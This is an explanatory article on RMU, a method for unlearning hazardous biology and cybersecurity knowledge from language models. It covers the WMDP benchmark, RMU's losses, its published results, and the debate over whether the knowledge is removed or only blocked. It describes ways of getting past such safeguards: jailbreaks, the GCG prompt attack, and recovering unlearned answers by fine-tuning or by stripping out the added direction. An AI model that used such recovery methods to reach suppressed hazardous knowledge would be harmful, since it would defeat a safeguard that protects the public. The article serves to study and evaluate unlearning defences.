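# Unlearning by Pushing Activations toward a Random Vector (RMU), and How Well It Lasts

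## What unlearning is meant to do, and how recovery is measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first took it up because of privacy law. If people can demand that a company delete their data, the company needs a way to delete what its models learned from that data. Later, in *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to remove from language models the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. They proposed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which uses further training to disrupt a model's internal processing of hazardous text while leaving its processing of other text mostly unchanged.

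Developers mostly protect their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and people keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past the refusal. Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the training data, though anyone who trains the model further can put the missing knowledge back. Unlearning is appealing because a model that had lost the knowledge could not reveal it in response to any prompt. Researchers disagree about whether RMU produces such a model, and the answer depends on what happens inside the model.

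### How a token passes through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Zephyr-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that many RMU experiments use, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Zephyr. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the value of the sum for one token at one layer. Papers also call it a "hidden state" or "representation".

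Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each token's vector separately: its input weights expand the vector into a longer one, a nonlinear function damps some of the entries, and its output weights turn what is left back into 4,096 numbers. If h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + W·m(ℓ)

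where a(ℓ) is the attention part's contribution, m(ℓ) is the long vector inside the MLP, and W is the matrix of output weights. Anything that W adds at an early layer stays in the sum and reaches every later layer, unless some later layer happens to cancel it. RMU depends on this. It disturbs the stream early and leaves the later layers to cope with the result.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Normally the model picks its next token from these scores. For a multiple-choice question, evaluators compare only the scores for A, B, C and D and take the highest as the answer. The model therefore cannot refuse, and the test can detect some knowledge that the model would decline to state in conversation.

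Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less text than the original training used. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to a chosen matrix W, so that the model computes with W + BA and only B and A change. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers to train instead of nearly 17 million. One such adapter in each of 32 layers still comes to over four million numbers, which is ample room to memorise the answers to a few thousand quiz questions. Recovering a score with a small adapter therefore does not by itself show that the knowledge was there all along.

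### What the model should forget, and what it should keep

Unlearning methods of this kind need a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set of text on which the model should stay as it was. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the same PubMed research papers that their question writers used for the test. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub, a code-hosting site, had a language model rate how much offensive technique each one contained, and kept only those that scored 9 or 10 out of 10. They did not give the method the test questions because they wanted it to remove a whole area of knowledge using only a limited sample of it.

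Li and colleagues collected general biology papers and general computer-science text to use as retain sets, but trained with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, since closely related text risked reteaching the model what it was supposed to lose. They still published the unused sets. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), who set out to recover the lost knowledge in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, use "retain set" to mean the subject-specific text and treat WikiText as a separate source.

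### WMDP and MMLU

Li and colleagues made the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 four-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Random guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cost over $200,000 in total to develop.

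The benchmark uses proxy questions because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Its writers identified where a language model might help an attacker, then asked about knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. They removed questions that experts flagged as too dangerous, but kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Zephyr scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track hazardous knowledge, at least in biology and for that model.

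A WMDP score is a narrow measurement. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they do not take a high score to mean that it could help one, since an attack also takes reasoning and planning. They also point out that many biology questions come from open-access papers that the models probably saw in training, so a right answer may reflect memory more than understanding. This matters less for studying unlearning, because a memorised fact can be lost and recovered like any other.

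Biology is the most useful of the three domains for measuring recovery. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety gain would outweigh the damage to general ability. Before unlearning, Zephyr scores 44.0% in cybersecurity, 19 points above guessing, and 63.7% in biology, almost 39 points above, so there is much less cybersecurity knowledge to remove or recover. Łucki and colleagues put their biology results first for this reason and describe the cybersecurity figures as more volatile.

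MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an older multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, measures general ability. This check is needed because wrecking the whole model would also bring its WMDP score down to 25%. If the WMDP score collapses while the MMLU score holds, the damage is at least selective. In recovery experiments, MMLU shows whether an attack that restored the hazardous answers also damaged other abilities. It also includes subjects close to the hazardous topics, such as virology and computer security, and scores on these show how far the forgetting has spread.

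The first release of the WMDP benchmark, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions and used an unlearning method called CUT. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, presented CUT as the method that defeated jailbreaks. A revision of the paper in May 2024 replaced CUT with RMU and cut the benchmark to its present size. The main text of the revised paper presents a jailbreak experiment and a relearning experiment as tests of RMU, but the appendix describing them still names CUT as the method in both. The two methods are similar, but CUT used keywords to create its control vector, while RMU uses a random vector, so results for one may not carry over exactly to the other.

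### Hosted models and released weights

How much a recovery experiment matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own machines, and outsiders only send text and get back tokens, perhaps with logits. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the same interface, which a customer could use to add hazardous knowledge. The company can still run the unlearning after the customer's training and before anyone uses the result, though having to repeat it after every such training run is a real burden. It can also keep the original model for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, who need the knowledge removed from the public version.

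Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't control what people who download them do to the model. They can train it on anything, and they can also change the activations in its residual stream while it runs.

Li and colleagues designed RMU for hosted models. They write that fine-tuning after unlearning falls outside their threat model, and that unlearning on WMDP does not address relearning in open models. They still see some benefit for open models, since anyone who downloads one and leaves it unmodified gets the unlearned version. Recovering the knowledge by fine-tuning RMU's published weights therefore does not contradict what Li and colleagues promised. Łucki and colleagues say that they give themselves more access than RMU assumes. They argue that full access shows whether the knowledge has left the weights, and that powerful open models make protection under full access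 increasingly desirable.

The first of these reasons also matters for hosted models. If the knowledge is still in the model behind some kind of block, any customer could reach it with a prompt that doesn't trigger the block.

### Gone or blocked

Suppose that a model's biology score falls from 65% to 30% after unlearning, while its MMLU score barely moves. The training may have erased the facts from the weights, or it may have added something that stops the model from using facts that are still there. The score would be 30% in either case, so it can't distinguish between them. Unlearning is shallow if it only blocks the knowledge, and deep if the knowledge stays unavailable even after someone removes the block.

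In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety claimed that ordinary safeguards teach a model to suppress what it knows, whereas unlearning removes the knowledge altogether. Li and colleagues are less certain in the paper. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a model's activations, and the probes did little better than chance at every layer. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide the information. But a few pages later they note that their training changes only three layers, and that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

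The second observation seems stronger. Probes measure activations, not weights. If RMU disrupts the residual stream at an early layer, the later layers may still store the same facts but never receive the inputs needed to retrieve them, and the probes would fail in that case too. In Zephyr, RMU changes three layers and leaves the other 29 unchanged.

The ideal test of unlearning is to remove the hazardous text from the original training data, train a new model on the rest, and see whether anyone can tell the unlearned model from the new one. Łucki and colleagues call this the gold standard of the field. Since retraining a large model on trillions of tokens is impractical, they propose a criterion that is easier to apply. They argue that unlearning has failed if there is at least one way to recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them only through training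 on data with little or no mutual information with the target knowledge. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one thing from another, so a Wikipedia article on a cathedral has almost none with virology.

Both halves rest on the same reasoning. If the model can answer the questions again after a recovery procedure that did not supply the answers, it must still have had them. For example, a prefix tuned on a handful of questions cannot contain the answers to a thousand others.

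The criterion is one-sided. A single successful recovery shows that the unlearning was shallow, but no number of failed attempts rules out a later success. "Significant" has no numerical threshold, so a rise from 30% to 36% is open to argument in a way that a rise to 60% is not. "Little mutual information" is in practice a judgement about subject matter. General biology papers are disjoint from the hazardous ones by construction, but a sceptic could argue that they still teach the model some biology useful for the test. Wikipedia text is safer from this objection, which is a good reason to run both.

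By this criterion, training on the answers also proves little. A model that has never seen any virology will soon score very well on WMDP if trained on the answer key, and so will an unlearned model, so a high score doesn't show whether unlearning erased the knowledge or only blocked it. Training on the forget set has the same weakness in a milder form, especially in biology, where the question writers worked from the papers in that set. The speed of recovery can still be informative. Any model will relearn with enough further training, as Łucki and colleagues acknowledge, but if a handful of documents restores answers to questions those documents don't cover, the model is unlikely to be learning them afresh.

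### The recovered share

Raw accuracies are awkward to compare across experiments, because models start from different scores and unlearning brings them down to different ones. The recovered share puts them on one scale:

recovered share = (accuracy after recovery − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

A hypothetical model scores 65% before unlearning, 30% after it, and 58% after an attempt to recover the knowledge. Unlearning removed 35 points and the attempt restored 28 of them, so the recovered share is 28/35, or 80%. Dividing 58 by 65 would wrongly suggest that 89% of the knowledge survived. By the same calculation, a model that scores 25% by guessing at random would have kept 38% of its knowledge.

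A share of zero means that the attempt recovered nothing, and a share above 100% means that the model performs better than it did before unlearning. If the share is far above 100%, the training has probably taught the model something new. The share measures only the outcome, so its interpretation depends on the training data. Recovering 80% by training on Wikipedia is strong evidence that the knowledge was blocked rather than removed, but the same result is hardly any evidence of this if the model was trained on the answer key.

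Small differences in recovered share mean little. On 1,273 biology questions, an accuracy of 58% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. Dividing by a gap of 35 points gives a standard error of 4 percentage points in the recovered share. In cybersecurity, where the gap may be only 15 points, the standard error in the recovered share is about 7 percentage points.

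## How RMU trains a model, and what its authors reported

RMU adjusts a language model's weights according to the activations at one layer, whereas training normally adjusts them according to how well the model predicts the next token. RMU uses activations because Li and colleagues think of them as encoding a model's knowledge, and expect that disturbing them will change the model's behavior. The training doesn't include wrong answers or refusals for the model to imitate.

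The procedure needs two copies of the model, one that stays frozen as a reference and one that training changes. It runs as follows:

1. Draw a random vector u of length 1 and multiply it by a number c. The result, c·u, is the target vector, and it stays the same until training ends.
2. Run the changing copy on a passage from the forget set and measure how far its activations at the chosen layer are from the target vector.
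3. Run both copies on a passage from the retain set and measure how far the changing copy's activations have drifted from the frozen copy's.
4. Multiply the drift by a large number α, add it to the distance from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to make the total smaller.
5. Repeat with new passages, alternating between biology and cybersecurity.

### The two losses

Let M(t) be the changing copy's activation for token t at the chosen layer, and M_frozen(t) the frozen copy's. For a passage of L tokens, the losses are

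forget loss = (1/L) Σ ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = (1/L) Σ ‖M(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

where ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector and each sum runs over the tokens of the passage.

It helps to split an activation into a part that lies along u, with length s, and a remainder r at right angles to u. By Pythagoras,

‖M(t) − c·u‖² = (s − c)² + ‖r‖²

so the forget loss reaches zero only if s equals c and r vanishes. It rewards adding a fixed amount of one direction, and it also rewards wiping out everything else. A model that achieved both perfectly would have the same activation for every token of every hazardous text, and that activation would carry no information about what the text says. Training needn't get that far. It can bring s close to c and leave much of r in place, so the formula alone doesn't tell us how much of the original information survives.

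The forget loss averages over every token, so the word "the" in a virology paper counts as much as the name of a virus. But "the" is also common in Wikipedia text, where the retain loss penalizes changes to its activation. Training can satisfy both losses only by using the parts of the activation that reflect the surrounding text.

Before the first update, the two copies are identical, so the retain loss and its gradient are zero, and the update comes from the forget loss alone. After that, the retain loss heavily penalises any change that also affects Wikipedia text. For Zephyr, the retain loss's weight, α, is 1,200. Both losses are squared distances, so a drift on Wikipedia text adds as much to the total loss as a miss on hazardous text about 35 (√1,200) times as long. Zephyr's target vector has length 6.5, and a miss by that full length on hazardous text would add only as much as a drift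 of 0.19 on Wikipedia text.

Li and colleagues plotted the length of the activations in Yi-34B, a larger open model, during training. On the forget set, the activations grew sharply after about 200 updates. On general biology papers and computer-science text, which the training didn't use, they stayed roughly as long as in the frozen model. This suggests that the retain loss protects more than Wikipedia articles. But activations can change direction without changing length, so the plot can't rule out damage to ordinary biology.

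### Why Wikipedia serves as the retain set

The two losses also help explain why RMU worked better with WikiText as the retain set than with the subject-specific texts that Li and colleagues had collected for it. If the forget set contains a paper on engineering a virus and the retain set contains one on how cells repair their DNA, the papers share much of their vocabulary, and many of their activations at an early layer are probably similar. The forget loss pushes these activations toward the target vector, while the retain loss, which has a much larger weight, keeps them close to their original values. As a result, either the unlearning stalls or the model still processes the hazardous text largely as it did before.

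Li and colleagues describe the risk as relearning the unlearned knowledge. "Relearning" is slightly misleading, because the retain loss only pulls activations back toward their values in the original model and never trains the model to predict the retain text. The effect is similar, though, when the retain text draws on the unlearned knowledge.

Using Wikipedia mostly removes the conflict, but it also removes most of the information about where the forgetting should stop. Nothing in the training distinguishes a dangerous fact about viruses from a harmless one. Li and colleagues concede that with WikiText "RMU cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain", and they encourage others to find a use for the subject-specific sets.

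### Which weights change

Li and colleagues searched over the choice of layer, from the third to the last, and over 150, 300 or 500 batches of training text. They also tuned α for each model. They settled on these values:

| Model | Layer ℓ | c | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |

The effect of c depends on how long a model's ordinary activations are, so the increase from 6.5 to 300 doesn't imply that RMU disturbs the larger models 46 times as much. The choice of c still matters, because Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that RMU works by making early activations longer than later layers can handle. Dang, Pham and colleagues later examined the effect of this steering more closely in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*.

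The released code counts layers from zero, so layer 7 is the eighth of Zephyr's 32. Li and colleagues found that they could compute both losses at this layer alone and update only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, which in Zephyr are layers 5, 6 and 7. This saves a lot of memory because training needs no gradients for the 24 later layers, which don't affect the losses, or for the five layers before layer 5, which stay frozen. The saving made it practical to apply RMU to the larger models.

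Within the three layers, Li and colleagues train only the MLPs, reasoning that these encode the model's knowledge. The released code changes only each MLP's output weights, the matrix W that acts on the MLP's internal vector m. In Zephyr, W has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so the three matrices contain about 176 million weights, or roughly 2.4% of the model.

This restriction limits what RMU can do to the knowledge inside a model. In layer 5, m is the same for any given text as it was before unlearning, because the earlier layers and the MLP's input weights haven't changed. Training can change only what W adds to the residual stream. Each column of W is multiplied by one entry of m, so the easiest way to shift activations on hazardous text without shifting them on Wikipedia text is to rewrite the columns whose entries are large on hazardous text and close to zero on Wikipedia. Those columns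 then add something like the target vector instead of what they added before. In layers 6 and 7, the inputs have already shifted, but training still changes only the output weights.

If those columns held facts about viruses, rewriting them destroys some of that information, and cleaning up the activations later can't restore it. Any facts in the other 29 layers remain, and those may be most of them.

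### What "random" means here

Li and colleagues draw each entry of u uniformly from the interval [0,1) and then scale the vector to length 1. None of the entries can be negative, which severely restricts the possible directions of u. Li and colleagues don't report the arithmetic below, which follows from the definition of u.

Take two independent draws with d entries each, before scaling. An entry averages 1/2, so the product of two matching entries averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the dot product of the two vectors is about d/4. The square of an entry averages 1/3, so each vector has a squared length of about d/3. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about

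(d/4) ÷ (d/3) = 0.75

which corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees. With 4,096 entries there is very little variation around this figure, and nearly every pair of draws has a cosine between 0.73 and 0.77.

By contrast, the usual way to choose a random direction is to draw each entry from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The positive and negative products in the dot product of two such vectors mostly cancel, so with 4,096 entries the vectors are almost at right angles, with a cosine typically within a few hundredths of zero.

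RMU's random vectors are alike because they all point in roughly the same direction as the vector whose entries are all equal. The cosine between that vector and any draw of u is about (1/2) ÷ √(1/3), or 0.87, an angle of 30 degrees. Three quarters of u's squared length lies along this shared direction, and the remaining quarter differs from one draw to the next. In Zephyr, the target vector has 4,096 entries, all between 0 and about 0.18.

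The released code draws a separate u for biology and for cybersecurity. By the same arithmetic, the two target vectors for Zephyr should have a cosine of about 0.75, so training pushes the activations for virology papers and hacking tutorials in largely the same direction.

The narrow range of directions also bears on Li and colleagues' explanation of RMU's success. CUT, the method in their first release, pushed activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to make them resemble those of a novice in the subject. After further experiments, they concluded that CUT succeeded because it made the activations longer, not because of the direction. RMU uses a random vector of the same length as CUT's, and they report no loss of performance from the switch.

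This is good evidence that the novice direction was unnecessary, but weaker evidence that any direction would work, because the vectors RMU can draw all point in similar directions. A test with Gaussian vectors would be more convincing.

### Scores before and after unlearning

Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. They evaluated the models on WMDP and MMLU, and tested conversation with MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn exchanges that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. They also ran three older unlearning methods on Zephyr for comparison.

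| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
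| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

RMU removed most of each model's score above guessing. In biology, Zephyr started 38.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing and lost 32.5 of those points, or 84%. Yi lost 89% of its margin and Mixtral lost 82%. MMLU scores fell by one or two points in each model. The Center for AI Safety has released the weights of the unlearned Zephyr as *Zephyr RMU*, a single model with both subjects targeted, so other researchers can examine the same model that produced these scores.

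Li and colleagues reasonably describe the WMDP scores of Zephyr and Yi as near random, but Zephyr's 31.2% in biology is somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing. On 1,273 questions, guessing has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the gap is five standard errors. Some of the knowledge may still affect its answers. Alternatively, the scrambled model might choose the same letter for nearly every question, and its score would then depend on how often that letter is correct.

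The older methods did much worse. LLMU trains a model to predict the forget text badly while keeping its outputs on normal text steady. SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to match the original's output probabilities on the retain set and depart from them on the forget set. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. Of the three, SCRUB removed the most biology knowledge, about half of Zephyr's margin above guessing, but with an MT-Bench score of 1.43, the model could barely hold a conversation. LLMU removed very little and still lowered the MT-Bench score to 1.00, the lowest possible.

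The comparison somewhat favors RMU, because SCRUB and SSD come from image classification and Li and colleagues had to adapt them. They tried several settings for each method, but they point out that SCRUB is known to struggle when, as here, the forget set contains only a small sample of what a model should lose. Because the older methods did so poorly on Zephyr, the team didn't try them on Yi or Mixtral. RMU's lead is too large for better tuning to explain easily, though two methods borrowed from another field are fairly easy to beat.

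None of the methods targeted chemistry, so it is a useful check on whether they affected other knowledge. Zephyr scored 45.8% on the chemistry questions both before and after RMU, while SSD lowered its score to 33.8%. RMU lowered Mixtral's score by half a point and Yi's by 3.2 points. After RMU, Zephyr's score fell from 68.1% to 63.2% in college biology and from 50% to 49% in college computer science. It fell much further in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget sets.

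Li and colleagues write that MT-Bench scores fell by 0.13 points for Zephyr and 0.54 for Yi, but the scores in their table imply falls of 0.23 and 0.06. The figures in the text may be left over from an earlier version of the experiment. The falls implied by the table are small, so RMU seems to leave ordinary conversation mostly intact.

### Forgetting physics, law and economics

To show that RMU is not specific to weapons, Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr to unlearn three ordinary subjects from MMLU. They built the forget sets from openly licensed textbooks, ranging from high-school to graduate level, and tested a related subject for each to see how much RMU damaged performance there too.

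| Subject to forget | Score on that subject (%) | Neighbouring subject | Score on the neighbour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |

Scores on all three subjects fell close to guessing. Unlearning economics worked best, since econometrics kept most of its score. Unlearning law also lowered the jurisprudence score by 34 points, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a significant failure of precision.

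They describe the drop in mathematics as small, and 5.4 points is small in raw terms. But Zephyr had scored only 9.6 points above guessing, so RMU removed more than half of that margin. The hazardous subjects are a somewhat easier case than these, because much of the text in the forget sets is specialised enough to look quite unlike ordinary text.

### The probes and the prompt attack

Li and colleagues trained four-way linear probes on the activations for half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. They did this at each layer, for biology and for cybersecurity, and the probes did little better than chance.

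They also tested one prompt per subject with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a prompt. GCG got answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but it got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps.

Li and colleagues conclude from the probes that RMU does more than hide knowledge, but this fits poorly with their own caveat about obfuscation. Both can be true only if obfuscation can be substantial, and the forget loss suggests that it can.

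That loss pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward a single point. The closer they get to it, the less they differ between questions, and a probe can only find an answer from those differences. Successful training should therefore produce poor probe accuracy at layer 7.

RMU also leaves Zephyr's activations unchanged up to and including layer 4. If probes fail at those layers, they would fail on the original Zephyr too, so the failure isn't evidence of forgetting. It only indicates that the model hasn't computed the answer by that point, or hasn't represented it in a form a linear probe can read.

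The probe may also have too little training data. Half of the biology questions is about 636 examples, while a four-way probe on Zephyr has more than 16,000 weights to fit. Such a probe can memorise its training questions and learn little that applies to new ones. Its failure on an unlearned model is informative only to the extent that the same probe succeeds on the original model.

The probes make it unlikely that RMU only taught the model to withhold answers at the last moment, as refusal training might. If it had, the later layers should still contain the answer in some readable form, and the probes would have had a fair chance of finding it. So the disruption probably happens before the model retrieves the answer. This fits the caveat at least as well as it fits the stronger claim. Li and colleagues' own fine-tuning test gives no reason to prefer the stronger claim either, since further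 training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the score.

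## How a fixed vector stops the model from answering

The weights of Zephyr before and after RMU are both public, so anyone can compare the two models' outputs on the same prompt. When asked how Thumb mode, a compact instruction format on ARM processors, affects the development of exploits, the original Zephyr begins a sensible answer about a 16-bit instruction set that makes programs smaller. The unlearned Zephyr outputs "Some, such as as in U, that is to be a after,100 percent", followed by blank lines and the occasional "The". The unlearned model can no longer write a sentence in response to this prompt, so its output is neither a refusal nor a wrong answer about processors.

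On a few hazardous prompts like this one, the two models' activations at the last token stay close together until the end of layer 7, where RMU computes its losses. There the cosine similarity between them drops sharply, and the length of the unlearned model's activation jumps. A few prompts and one token position can't show how uniform the effect is, but the jump agrees with the growth in length that Li and colleagues plotted for Yi-34B. It also suggests that the changed weights add a long vector to the residual stream on hazardous text and almost nothing new on other text.

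An added vector can do a lot of damage because Zephyr rescales every activation to a standard length before attention or an MLP uses it. Suppose an activation has length 2 and training adds a vector of length 6.5 at right angles to it. (Zephyr's c is 6.5, and the 2 is invented.) By Pythagoras, the sum has length 6.8. Rescaling then shrinks the original part to 2/6.8, or 29%, of its usual strength without removing any of it. The rest is the added vector, which was not in the activations the later layers were originally trained to process. The cosine between the old and new activations is also 0.29.

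### The token-confidence argument

Dang and colleagues give a more formal account of why the output falls apart. They assume that in a well-unlearned model the activation of every token in a hazardous text, at the chosen layer, is

M(t) = c·u + ε

where ε is a small error that follows a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, with variance η in each entry. Let G stand for everything the model does after that layer, up to and including the logits. If ε is small, a linear approximation gives

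logits ≈ G(c·u) + J·ε

where J is the matrix of derivatives of G at c·u. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so the logits follow a normal distribution with mean G(c·u) and covariance η·J·Jᵀ. Dang and colleagues prove this much, given the assumption and the approximation.

The mean doesn't depend on the prompt. If the assumption holds, a question about ARM processors and a question about influenza produce the same logits, apart from a little scatter, because the later layers receive the same activations. That would be enough to stop the model from answering, and it would also explain why the same few tokens keep recurring in the gibberish.

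Dang and colleagues also claim that steering activations toward c·u lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it generates. The proof doesn't establish this, because G(c·u) could include a very high score for one token, and the model would then confidently give the same word in reply to every hazardous question. To link random logits to low confidence, they rely on a hypothesis based on earlier findings that neural networks tend to produce lower scores for unfamiliar inputs.

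To test it, they had Zephyr generate 30 tokens for each of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP and recorded the highest logit at every step. They did this for the original model and for versions unlearned with c set to 1, 2, 5 and 10. After RMU, the highest logits were mostly lower and more tightly bunched, and roughly followed a bell curve. So the hypothesis seems right for Zephyr, though the measure is imperfect, because adding the same number to every logit would change the highest one without changing any token's probability.

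They also suggest that a larger c could make the logits more random, since the variance of c·u is c² times that of u, which would give the later layers more varied inputs. But RMU draws u once and keeps it, so c·u varies only between training runs, not within a single unlearned model.

The same assumption explains why the GCG attack failed on the unlearned Yi-34B. GCG picks replacement tokens by their gradients, which estimate how much each change would help the attacker. If every hazardous prompt leads to nearly the same activation, changing a token makes almost no difference to anything after that layer, and the gradients are close to zero. Dang and colleagues count this as robustness. The model does resist GCG, but a search without useful gradients can fail even when a string that would work exists.

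### How c affects alignment with u

The whole explanation depends on activations on hazardous text ending up near c·u. Dang and colleagues support this assumption with a derivation and a measurement.

The derivation treats the gap between the target and the average original activation, h, as noise, and looks for the c that minimizes the effect of this noise on a later layer. They replace the layers in between with a linear map A. The effect is then a quadratic function of c, and setting its derivative to zero gives

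c = (‖A(h − ε)‖ ÷ ‖A·u‖) · cos(A·u, A(h − ε))

From this they conclude that a larger c goes with closer alignment between u and the activations. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion also requires assuming that A roughly preserves angles and reading the formula backwards. The formula gives the best c for a given activation, whereas in RMU the developer chooses c first and training then moves the activation.

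The measurement is more convincing. The cosine between u and the layer-7 activations for the texts in both forget sets rose steadily with c, and most of the values were close to 1 for c = 5 and c = 10.

The Pythagorean theorem gives much the same result without the linear map. If an activation has length s along u and a remainder r perpendicular to u, its cosine with u is s ÷ √(s² + ‖r‖²). With a remainder of length 2, as in the example above, the cosine is 0.45 when s is 1, 0.71 when s is 2, 0.93 when s is 5 and 0.98 when s is 10.

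The remainder stays the same in this calculation, so training could just add c·u to the original activation and still produce cosines close to 1. The "small random error" ε would then be the entire original activation, which isn't random and isn't very small compared with 6.5. To find out whether the original information is gone, researchers have to remove the added direction and test what the model can still answer.

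As Dang and colleagues increased c, WMDP scores fell faster and further, but MMLU scores eventually dropped significantly too.

### Why one value of c fails at deeper layers

Dang and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr at every layer from 3 to 31, with c fixed at 6.5. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and mostly failed from layer 11 onward. At the early layers, activations on hazardous text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward it during training. At the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and training barely changed their length.

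They connect this to how sensitive the layers are to noise. They added a fixed noise vector to the average activation on hazardous text and measured the squared change in a later layer's output, relative to the squared length of that output. In the original Zephyr, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models, deeper layers were less sensitive. They infer that disrupting a deeper layer takes a larger c.

The forget loss itself suggests why training gets stuck. Suppose an activation of length n lies at right angles to u. Its squared distance from the target is n² + c². Simply adding c·u brings this down to n², so the fraction of the loss that training can remove this way is

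c² ÷ (n² + c²)

That share is 91% when c = 6.5 and n = 2, and under 10% when c = 6.5 and n = 20. To remove the rest, the three trained MLPs would have to cancel what all the earlier layers had put into the residual stream, which differs from token to token. This is much harder to learn than adding one constant vector.

A later control experiment fits this explanation well. In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) set RMU's target to zero. Zephyr's average WMDP score fell only from 54.8% to 53.9%, even though a model that reached this target would have nothing left in its activations on hazardous text. With c = 0, adding a constant vector removes none of the loss, and training evidently did not make the model forget in any other way.

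Dang and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive RMU, makes the target's length depend on the activation it replaces:

target = β·‖M_frozen(t)‖·u

They tried β = 2, 3, 5 and 10 and report results for 5. This value makes the target five times as long as the original activation at every layer, so by the formula above, adding the target vector removes 25/26 of the loss, or 96%.

Compared with RMU at c = 6.5, Adaptive RMU lowered the average biology score by a further 13.1 points across layers 3 to 10 and 15.6 points across layers 11 to 31. It lowered the average cybersecurity score by a further 3.6 and 9.6 points. Dang and colleagues report overall improvements of 14.3 points for biology and 6.6 for cybersecurity, but they give the two ranges equal weight even though the first has 8 layers and the second has 21. Weighting each layer equally gives about 14.9 and 7.9 points.

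This comparison is somewhat unfair to RMU, because a developer could use a value of c other than 6.5 at layer 20. Li and colleagues set c to 300 for Yi-34B at layer 15. The comparison shows only that one value of c fails at the deeper layers. With Adaptive RMU, the developer doesn't have to search for a new value at each of those layers, though Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they still had to tune β by hand.

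Adaptive RMU's benefit is doubtful at layer 7, where RMU already works. Dang and colleagues report that WMDP scores, 28.8% in both biology and cybersecurity with RMU, fall to 23.7% and 26.5% with Adaptive RMU, but MMLU also falls from 56.8% to 55.0%. Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they reran both methods. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found no gain, with average WMDP scores of 28.6% for Adaptive RMU and 28.2% for RMU, and almost identical MMLU scores. A longer target probably causes slightly more forgetting and slightly more damage to the model's other abilities.

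### Whether the target has to be random

In RMU and Adaptive RMU, the added direction is random and does not represent any concept the model has learned. Several later methods keep the two-loss design but change the target, so comparing them with RMU can show how much the randomness contributes.

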